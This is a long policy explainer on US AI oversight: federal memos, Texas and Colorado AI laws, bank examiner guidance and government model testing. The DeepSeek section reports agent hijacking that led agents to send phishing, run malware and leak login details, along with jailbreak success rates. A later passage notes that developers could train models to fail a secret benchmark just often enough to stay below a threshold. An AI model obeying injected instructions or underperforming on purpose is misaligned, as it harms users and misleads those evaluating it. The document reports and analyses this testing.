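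The words "principal basis" leave the most room for argument. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, said that AI used to help evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which needs closer scrutiny (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are consistent only if the AI's output isn't a principal basis for deciding who gets the job.

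Suppose a tool scores 500 applicants, and a hiring manager reads the top 50 applications and chooses one. The manager made the final choice, but the score was the only basis for rejecting the other 450. An assessor should therefore ask how many of the low-scoring applications a person read, and how often that person overruled the score.

The rules also do not cover AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

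### What inventories and GAO reviews have found

Agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish the list. In February 2026 GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. The department could fill in every required field without disclosing how often a tool identifies the wrong person.

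The Department of Defense does not have to list its individual uses of AI, but it told GAO that it had 378 as of February 2026. In October, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on responsible use in the department, found problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office in charge define who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI, and how often the forum should meet. These are basic matters, comparable to those in GOVERN 2.1, and the department has had a responsible AI programme since 2022.

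GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. Neither review established how many systems had failed a test or been switched off by an agency for breaking OMB's rules, so the reviews are better evidence of the state of the paperwork than of the safety of the systems.

### Contract terms for federal suppliers

OMB's memoranda affect private companies through contracts. M-25-21 recommends that agencies document a product's abilities and limits, find out where its training data came from, test it in real-world conditions and monitor it after purchase. Agencies should also stop suppliers from using government data to improve their commercial products without permission. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers how agencies buy AI, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

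The buying advice in M-25-21 does not cite the AI RMF either, so an agency that wants a supplier to follow the framework should write that into the contract. A clause that only requires the supplier to "follow the NIST AI RMF" would be hard to enforce, because the supplier could choose which subcategories to follow.

A stronger clause would specify version 1.0 and the relevant subcategories, and set a criterion for each subcategory, as the hospital did for its email assistant. It should also specify who runs the tests, who sees the full results and whether an update triggers a new test.

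The agency can then refuse the product, withhold payment or end the contract if the supplier fails. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies about its results can owe three times the government's loss if the lie matters to a federal payment. A precise clause makes such a lie much easier to prove.

### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

Texas doesn't require companies to use the AI RMF. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of mostly intentional harms. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Different results for different groups do not alone prove intent to discriminate. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, note that the Act also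 expands the state's power to investigate companies.

The attorney general enforces the Act, and private individuals cannot sue under it. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, data, metrics, known limitations and safeguards. A company that has worked through the framework's Map and Measure functions will already have most of that information.

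The attorney general must then give the company 60 days to fix any violation and change its policies. If the company does not, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. State agencies can also suspend the licence of a company that a court has found in violation, if the attorney general recommends further action.

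Under one of the defences, a company is not liable if it "discovers a violation" through an internal review process and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework for AI risk. The other recognised frameworks probably include the AI RMF itself and ISO/IEC 42001.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks applicants for rented flats, and one of its engineers secretly makes the software mark down people of a certain religion. To use this defence, the company would have to prove that:

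1. it had an internal review process
2. this process, and not some other event, led it to discover what the engineer had done
3. it substantially complied with the profile or another recognised framework.

The company could prove the second point with a dated review that compares the old and new versions of the software. The third is harder to prove, because the profile only suggests actions and the Act does not define "substantially". It would help the company to keep a list of the actions it chose, a record of its reasons for leaving out the rest, and evidence that staff carried out the chosen ones before the violation.

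Some lawyers have described a broader defence. DLA Piper (2025) presented substantial compliance as a safe harbour of its own, separate from discovering a violation. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* says the Act "specifically offers a safe harbor" for substantial compliance, and suggests that clients align their programmes with frameworks such as the AI RMF. But the Act's reference to NIST is part of a list of ways to discover a violation. The sentence is clumsy, and a court might read it differently. Still, a company that adopts the profile and never finds the engineer's change should not count on this protection.

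The other defences on the list also make the NIST defence less important. A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Neither defence requires a risk framework, so a company that found the engineer's change after a tenant complained would not need to prove that it followed the NIST framework. A company might even argue that the attorney general's own letter was such feedback, though that reading would leave the state with very little to enforce.

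The NIST defence therefore matters mainly when a company finds a problem by reviewing records or code rather than by testing. The provision does not require the company to fix the problem. The 60-day notice gives the company a reason to do so, but only once the attorney general is involved.

The future of the Texas Act depends partly on federal policy. When he signed it in June 2025, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding.

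### Colorado: a link to NIST that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than the Texas law. It required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company that used AI for these decisions could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. It would not have needed to discover a violation first.

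This provision never took effect. On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original Act was due to start, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. It also removes the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies therefore have less need to prove under the Act that they took reasonable care.

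Colorado's replacement law focuses on transparency. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. Companies must document their systems, keep records, make disclosures and respect certain consumer rights. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) adds that the law has special provisions for insurers, lenders and organisations covered by federal health privacy law.

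The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. xAI argued that the original Act was unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The attorney general has until 1 January to issue rules defining "materially influence". A lender in Denver can still use the AI RMF to organise its records, but it should not tell its board that the framework provides a defence under the new law.

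### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. On 4 November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for its examiners on how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary business. The OCC wrote the guide with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The OCC's guide has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It creates no new obligations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks must still operate safely and soundly and obey the law. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats the guide as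 a sign of what examiners may look at.

**Risk tiers.** The OCC's illustrative method suggests sorting AI uses into tiers by their possible consequences, how much power the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster lists other factors a bank could consider, including whether it can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data are.

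A bank might use an agent that freezes accounts when it suspects fraud. The bank can unfreeze an account within hours, but by then the customer may have missed a rent payment. If the agent acts without asking anyone, the bank has good reason to put it in a high risk tier, even if the software is simple. The agent would be less risky if it only warned a member of staff.

Higher-stakes uses may need broader, stricter, more frequent and more independent testing. Examiners may also consider whether a bank monitors rare failures as well as average performance. If a test on 2,000 ordinary transactions finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, by the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. At a bank that handles 50,000 transactions a day, that could mean up to about 75 wrongly frozen accounts a day.

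The OCC groups internal audit and independent challenge with testing, documentation and supplier supervision, all of which provide evidence that a bank's controls still work. Independent challenge means that people who did not build or choose the system question the decisions about it. A bank's internal audit department usually reports to a committee of the board, so an executive such as the head of payments cannot simply tell it to drop a finding. MEASURE 1.3 in the AI RMF has no such safeguard.

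The AI RMF and the OCC's guide overlap considerably, but the examiner has powers that a NIST employee lacks:

| Subject | What the AI RMF suggests | What an OCC examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Set and document a tolerance for AI risk | Ask how AI affects the bank's existing risks, but not require a separate tolerance for AI |
| Inventory | Keep a list of AI systems | Compare the list with what staff use |
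| Stopping a system | Have a working way to deactivate it | Ask who can intervene and see evidence that they are able to |
| Independent review | Involve people who did not develop the system | Read the internal audit reports and question the auditors |
| Access to evidence | None, unless the organisation agrees | Inspect the bank's records under banking law |
| Result of a serious failure | None from NIST | Criticism and, for unsafe or unlawful conduct, formal orders and fines |

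In the last row, the examiner cannot penalise the bank just for departing from the guide. The examiner would have to show, for example, that freezing the accounts broke a consumer protection law or that the bank was operating unsafely.

Older kinds of model come under separate guidance, which the OCC also revised in 2026. The new version replaces guidance from 2011 and covers validation, monitoring and governance. The OCC states that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" and expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly, and the November guide is mainly for these newer systems.

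Some bankers wanted firmer answers. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asked who is accountable if an AI agent's decisions begin to harm one group more than others. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) responded to a related worry by arguing that banks have to deal with these risks whether or not regulators produce definitive guidance. Stanley is right as a matter of law, but a bank without guidance still has to guess how much testing an examiner will consider enough.

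### Do legal rewards turn guidance into a checklist?

NIST wrote the AI RMF so that a hospital and a music service could use it differently. Critics of legal defences based on compliance worry that this flexibility will disappear once the framework affects lawsuits. A company's staff will first produce the documents its lawyers think would persuade a judge. The company could also see a test that might reveal a serious fault as a liability, because the other side in a lawsuit would have access to the results.

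The Homeland Security inventory lends this worry some support because it was complete but contained little detail about performance. The inventory was a reporting duty, not a legal defence, but a company that wants protection at the lowest cost has a similar incentive to do no more than fill in the form.

Companies can reasonably argue that they need to know in advance what the law expects, because after an accident almost any precaution they left out looks obvious. A small company that makes hiring software cannot afford to take every precaution, and "reasonable care" does not tell it which to choose. A recognised framework gives the company a place to start and its insurer and customers something to check. A standard that seems too vague may be replaced, as in Colorado, where Shook, Hardy & Bacon list vagueness among the faults that the new law removed. Companies there will have clearer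 duties to inform people and keep records, but a lender could perform all of them and still use a model that wrongly rejects good applicants.

Both sides have a point, but how a legal defence is designed matters more than whether one exists. Colorado's original defence would have rewarded a company for having a programme. The Texas defence, read literally, rewards a company whose programme found a problem, which is much harder to do with paperwork alone. Texas could improve its defence by requiring the company to fix what it finds within a set time. A legislature could also require companies to set their criteria before testing and keep the full results.

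The Texas defence creates another difficulty because it refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile. When NIST revises the profile, the standard for the defence will change without a vote in the Texas legislature. Because the profile's wording can now affect the outcome of a lawsuit, companies have a reason to lobby for weaker wording, and NIST has to consider how a judge might read advice it wrote for engineers.

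## How the federal government tests AI models itself

The federal government tests some AI models itself, while bank examiners and state attorneys general work mainly from company records. Developers can volunteer for this testing through two channels. CAISI, NIST's testing centre, examines models under agreements with the companies that make them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate process for models that may be unusually good at hacking.

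Both channels produce evaluations, which differ from an audit under the AI RMF in several ways:

| | Audit under the AI RMF | CAISSI's tests | Tests under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation and how it builds or uses a system | A model, often before its release | A model's cyber capabilities |
| Criterion | A limit from a law, a contract or the organisation's own policy | Usually none, only a comparison with other models | A classified threshold |
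| Who sees the result | Whoever commissioned the audit | The developer and the government, and sometimes the public | The government, which shares it with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Effect of a bad result | Depends on who relies on the audit | The developer may change the model | The model counts as "covered", and the developer may offer early access to it |

Suppose the hospital's email assistant runs on a model that CAISI has tested. The hospital's assessor could use CAISI's result as evidence for MEASURE 2.7, but that result covers only the model, so she would still have to test the assistant as the hospital has set it up.

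### What developers give CAISSI

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. It has since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models.

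Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none. An ordinary model may refuse to write code that breaks into a router, and the tester then doesn't learn whether it could have written it. Removing the safeguards shows what the model would do for someone who had bypassed them. However, testing this version doesn't show how well the released product's safeguards work, so a full evaluation needs both versions.

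Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use knowledge of real attacks that they could not put in a public benchmark.

Developers decide what to do with CAISI's findings. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI. It also noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) but none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may report its findings privately, but it leaves outsiders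 with little information for judging that work.

The Congressional Research Service, which writes analyses for Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every leading developer. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three newer agreements without explanation, Transformer reported.

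CAISI's work may have more effect when the government is the customer, because a buyer can choose another model if one gets a bad result. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI during procurement.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. On 30 September 2025, the centre released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously issued a comprehensive assessment of DeepSeek against leading US models.

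NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the design. The DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISSI ran 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The main results were:

| Subject | Result |
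|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest, it solved over 20% more tasks. |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. |
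| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. The figure for the US models was 8%. |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models on model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. |

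Agent hijacking is prompt injection aimed at an agent. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. Jailbreaking is an attack by the user, who words a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would increase bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

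### How far the DeepSeek results go

The cost finding is based on a comparison of DeepSeek's V3.1 with one American model, GPT-5-mini, though its headline is that DeepSeek models cost more to use than "comparable U.S. models". A set of tasks that costs $100 to complete with V3.1 costs about $65 with GPT-5-mini. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Opus 4 is also cheaper than V3.1. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so a company can run the models on its own computers at a different cost.

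The size of the performance gap depends on the benchmark. NIST later used the same method to evaluate Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported scores for seven models. All seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but their scores ranged from 16.7% to 73.5% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A customer who asks a model general questions might hardly notice a difference that matters a great deal to a security team.

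A ratio such as "12 times more likely" is also hard to interpret without a base rate. It could mean that 12 in 100 agents were hijacked compared with 1 in 100, or 60 in 100 compared with 5 in 100. The hospital will not accept even one leaked record, so it would have to test its assistant thoroughly in either case, whichever country the model came from.

The sharpest criticism concerns what the report implies about DeepSeek's intentions. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford argues that NIST turned open science into a security scare, though he labels his conclusions about NIST's motives as opinion. He points out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data exfiltration. The stolen login details do not contradict this, because the agents in CAISI's tests gave them away on a simulated attacker's instructions, not because DeepSeek had built the models to spy.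 Hartford is right that a model with weak defences differs from one designed to spy on its users, but the weakness is still serious because attackers can use it to steal passwords, and CAISI's hijacking tests measured it directly.

The jailbreaking result matters most to companies that offer a DeepSeek model to the public. A criminal who downloads the weights does not need a jailbreaking prompt. NIST noted in a later assessment that people who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

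CAISI compared one Chinese company with two American ones, so the study could not show whether the security problems were typical of Chinese models. The later assessment suggests that the problems vary, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

### Which results still appear

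In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the halt, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", saying that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

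NIST still published some assessments despite the halt. On 17 July, it published the assessment of GLM-5.2. It then published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August. All three models are Chinese. CAISI has agreements to test the leading American models, but NIST lists no assessment of one since the halt. A bank choosing between GLM-5.3 and an American model can therefore read the government's findings only on GLM-5.3.

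The reports on Chinese models also seem to cover less than before. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had asked for this research, and the DeepSeek report included it. Without such results, it would be harder to tell whether newer Chinese models repeat more or fewer official narratives.

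The reports that do appear give buyers information they cannot easily get elsewhere. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 scored well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI had created itself and whose questions had not leaked into training data. One claim placed GLM-5.2's coding ability higher, between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

CAISI also combines its benchmarks into a single scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them (10 to 1). If the weaker model solves only 10% (1 to 9), the stronger one should solve about 53% (10 to 9). The scale lets CAISI estimate how long ago American models reached the level of a new Chinese one. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight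 months behind the frontier in spring 2026. A single number is convenient for policy, but it can hide a smaller gap in a dangerous skill such as hacking.

CAISI has continued to publish guidance on methods, including the November draft on uplift studies and the October practices for AI incidents. Other testers can use this guidance to carry out studies, but it doesn't describe what any particular model can do, so a hospital that reads all of it must still run or pay for its own tests.

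### Executive Order 14409

The testing process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official title of Executive Order 14409, covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and NIST has a consulting role through the Commerce Department. The process has five steps:

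1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
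5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners get the model early so that they can defend themselves. A water company, for example, could use it to find and fix flaws in its control systems before criminals had access to a similarly powerful model. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

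The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, government testers could receive it as early as 30 January, 61 days before the public release. If the partners and the public got it on the same day, the testers would have at most 30 days before release. They might have far fewer, because "up to 30 days" sets no minimum and a developer could offer three.

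The order also doesn't specify what happens if the tests show that a model is dangerous. It states that the section on testing does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer could therefore learn from the NSA that its model can hack into power stations and still release it on schedule without breaching the order.

But the bar applies only to that section, and the government has powers under other laws. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. After these cases, a developer may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test, but it may also hesitate to volunteer because the test could give officials the evidence they need for a restriction. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider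 how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance with the order.

The same analysis identifies several weaknesses in a voluntary scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets and leaves some technical responsibilities unclear. Federal systems holding sensitive details about the most capable models would also be an attractive target for spies. Some bills in Congress would make testing compulsory, which would address refusals but not the problems of time, money and security.

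### The framework that the White House finished in August

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework but did not release the document, the test metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials also would not say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

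Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that the big companies had already read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the rules.

For example, a company with 30 employees might plan to publish a model's weights without knowing how the review works, what it would have to hand over or how many weeks to set aside. A large competitor that has read the framework can plan its release around the review. The small company also needs early advice more, because it can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

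In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) confirmed that CAISSI plays a role in the framework but gave no details. In September, Trump had asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that they were policing themselves, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

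Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense because developers who knew the tasks could train a model to fail just often enough to stay below the threshold. But knowing how long the review lasts, who conducts it or how to challenge a mistake would not help a company cheat on a hacking test. The White House could publish these rules and still classify the tasks and the threshold.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

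NIST already combines secret data with public results in a less sensitive field. In July 2026, it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which measures how well models perform useful tasks. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, according to the agency's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

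The overview by NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model, which NIST runs on the available datasets and scores the same way as every other model.

For example, a city's emergency service could supply video of road accidents and ask which models can identify the moment of a collision. The service would get careful measurements without building its own test, and developers would learn how their models compare on previously unseen material.

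NIST withholds the data partly so that developers cannot train their models on it. The emergency service may also be unwilling to publish videos that show injured people. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty.

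The platform is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model, so buyers couldn't use its leaderboard to compare models. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can add them, so the tasks may not be the ones that matter most to the public. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a poor score can keep a private model off the leaderboard.

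NIST acknowledges that the scores prove little so far. It warns in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and states that a result is not an endorsement. A hospital could not infer from a model's good score on genomics images how well it reads chest X-rays, even if the supplier advertised the model as "NIST-tested".

### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The same article reported that UK AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

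The shortage of money limits how many models CAISI can test and how thoroughly. A bill that a House committee considered in June, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make it harder for a future administration to change or abolish the centre. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may want better testing, but it could also benefit from dealing with one sympathetic federal office instead of many states.

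Three people led the centre between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, a decision that Transformer linked partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting director, and ABC News reported in November that it still had no permanent head.

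Despite this history, CAISI has kept testing models, and people in Washington regard its staff as some of the government's strongest technical experts, according to Transformer. But those experts had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. Fall had reportedly been briefed on Mythos's abilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. The decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

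### Moving closer to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters attributed this to the news website The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The exact arrangement remains uncertain because the sources were anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

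On 4 October, Trump also announced a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). That month he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI.

Supporters of the move can point to the Mythos decision. CAISI had tested the model but was too far from the people who decided. The White House official quoted by The Information blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. ABC News reports that some people also expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. The case for the move is plausible, because even an excellent test has no effect if the people deciding on a model hear about it a week later.

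Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Politics could affect the results without anyone falsifying a number. An adviser who wanted a model on the market before a summit could ask for a shorter test or classify an embarrassing summary. If the testers work for that adviser and outsiders never see the report, nobody independent is likely to notice.

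Some people defend secrecy, and their case is strong for hacking tests. A detailed report on how a model broke into a power station's software would help anyone who wanted to do the same before the operator fixed the flaw. Even Budd, who wants CAISSI to publish, praises the NSA's expertise and supports its role in protecting critical infrastructure. Attackers can reuse the details of a successful hack the same day. This limits the Associated Press's comparison of AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, because crash data don't help anyone cause an accident.

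The argument for secrecy does not cover everything that the government now withholds. A summary of how often a released American model obeys hidden instructions would give an attacker little help, and CAISI published this kind of result for DeepSeek. Because the DeepSeek report was public, readers could see that its cost claim depended on GPT-5-mini and decide how much weight to give it. If the NSA's classified benchmark has a similar flaw, a developer might delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one, and outside researchers could not find the error.

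The British institute has close links to political leaders, but some of its findings still become public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public documents on their models list vulnerabilities the institute found. CAISSI's officials could likewise advise the White House and publish summaries of their tests of American models, after giving developers time to fix any flaw that an attacker could use.

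## Whether a federal agency should write the audit methods

The federal government tests only a few models itself, so private auditors will have to examine most of the AI that employers, banks and hospitals use. Someone has to decide which methods they use. Suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants and hires an auditor to check whether it disadvantages women. The auditor must choose which applications to count, which groups to compare and how to treat applicants who did not state their sex. Each choice can change the result for the same software.

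Four kinds of author could settle these questions:

| Who writes the method | Example | Why an auditor would follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, as voluntary guidance | The draft guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2 | A client or a contract asks for it |
| A private standards body, by consensus | ISO/IEC 42001, for audits of management systems | A certificate depends on it, or an agency has adopted it |
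| A regulator, as a binding rule | New York City's bias audit for hiring software | The client faces penalties without a valid audit |
| The auditor | A security firm's own procedure for red-teaming | The firm wants to protect its reputation |

Governments often mix these. An agency can, for example, cite a private standard in a regulation and so make it binding.

### The federal preference for private standards

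The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use private, voluntary consensus standards instead of technical standards unique to the government, with some exceptions. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), whose revised version took effect on 27 January 2016, explains how to apply this rule to buying and regulation. The aim is to draw on private expertise and avoid writing a government standard where an existing one would do.

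To qualify, a document must come from a body that is open to interested parties, handles objections fairly and offers an appeals process. The body must decide by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. It must also involve a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating, so a committee of hiring-software vendors would fail even if all its members voted the same way.

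An agency can depart from the rule if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "impractical". OMB defines that word broadly, to cover a standard that would not meet the agency's needs, would be ineffective, or would be more burdensome or less useful than another. An agency that uses a government standard instead must report its reasons to OMB through NIST. If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency may write its own or ask a standards organisation to produce one.

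The exceptions may matter more than the rule for AI audits. For example, an agency that wants its contractors to audit their hiring software for bias could reasonably call ISO/IEC 42001 ineffective for that purpose, because the standard has no formula for comparing how often men and women pass the screening. The agency could then write a formula itself. NIST has even more freedom when it writes voluntary guidance for private auditors, because the Circular's duty applies to the standards that agencies use in their own work.

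OMB also says that agencies ordinarily need to scrutinise a test method less closely if it is mainly empirical than if it rests on less objective factors. Counting how many women the software advances is empirical, so an agency could take that method from a private body with little risk. Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is a judgement, which the agency might still want to make itself.

### NTIA's 2024 report

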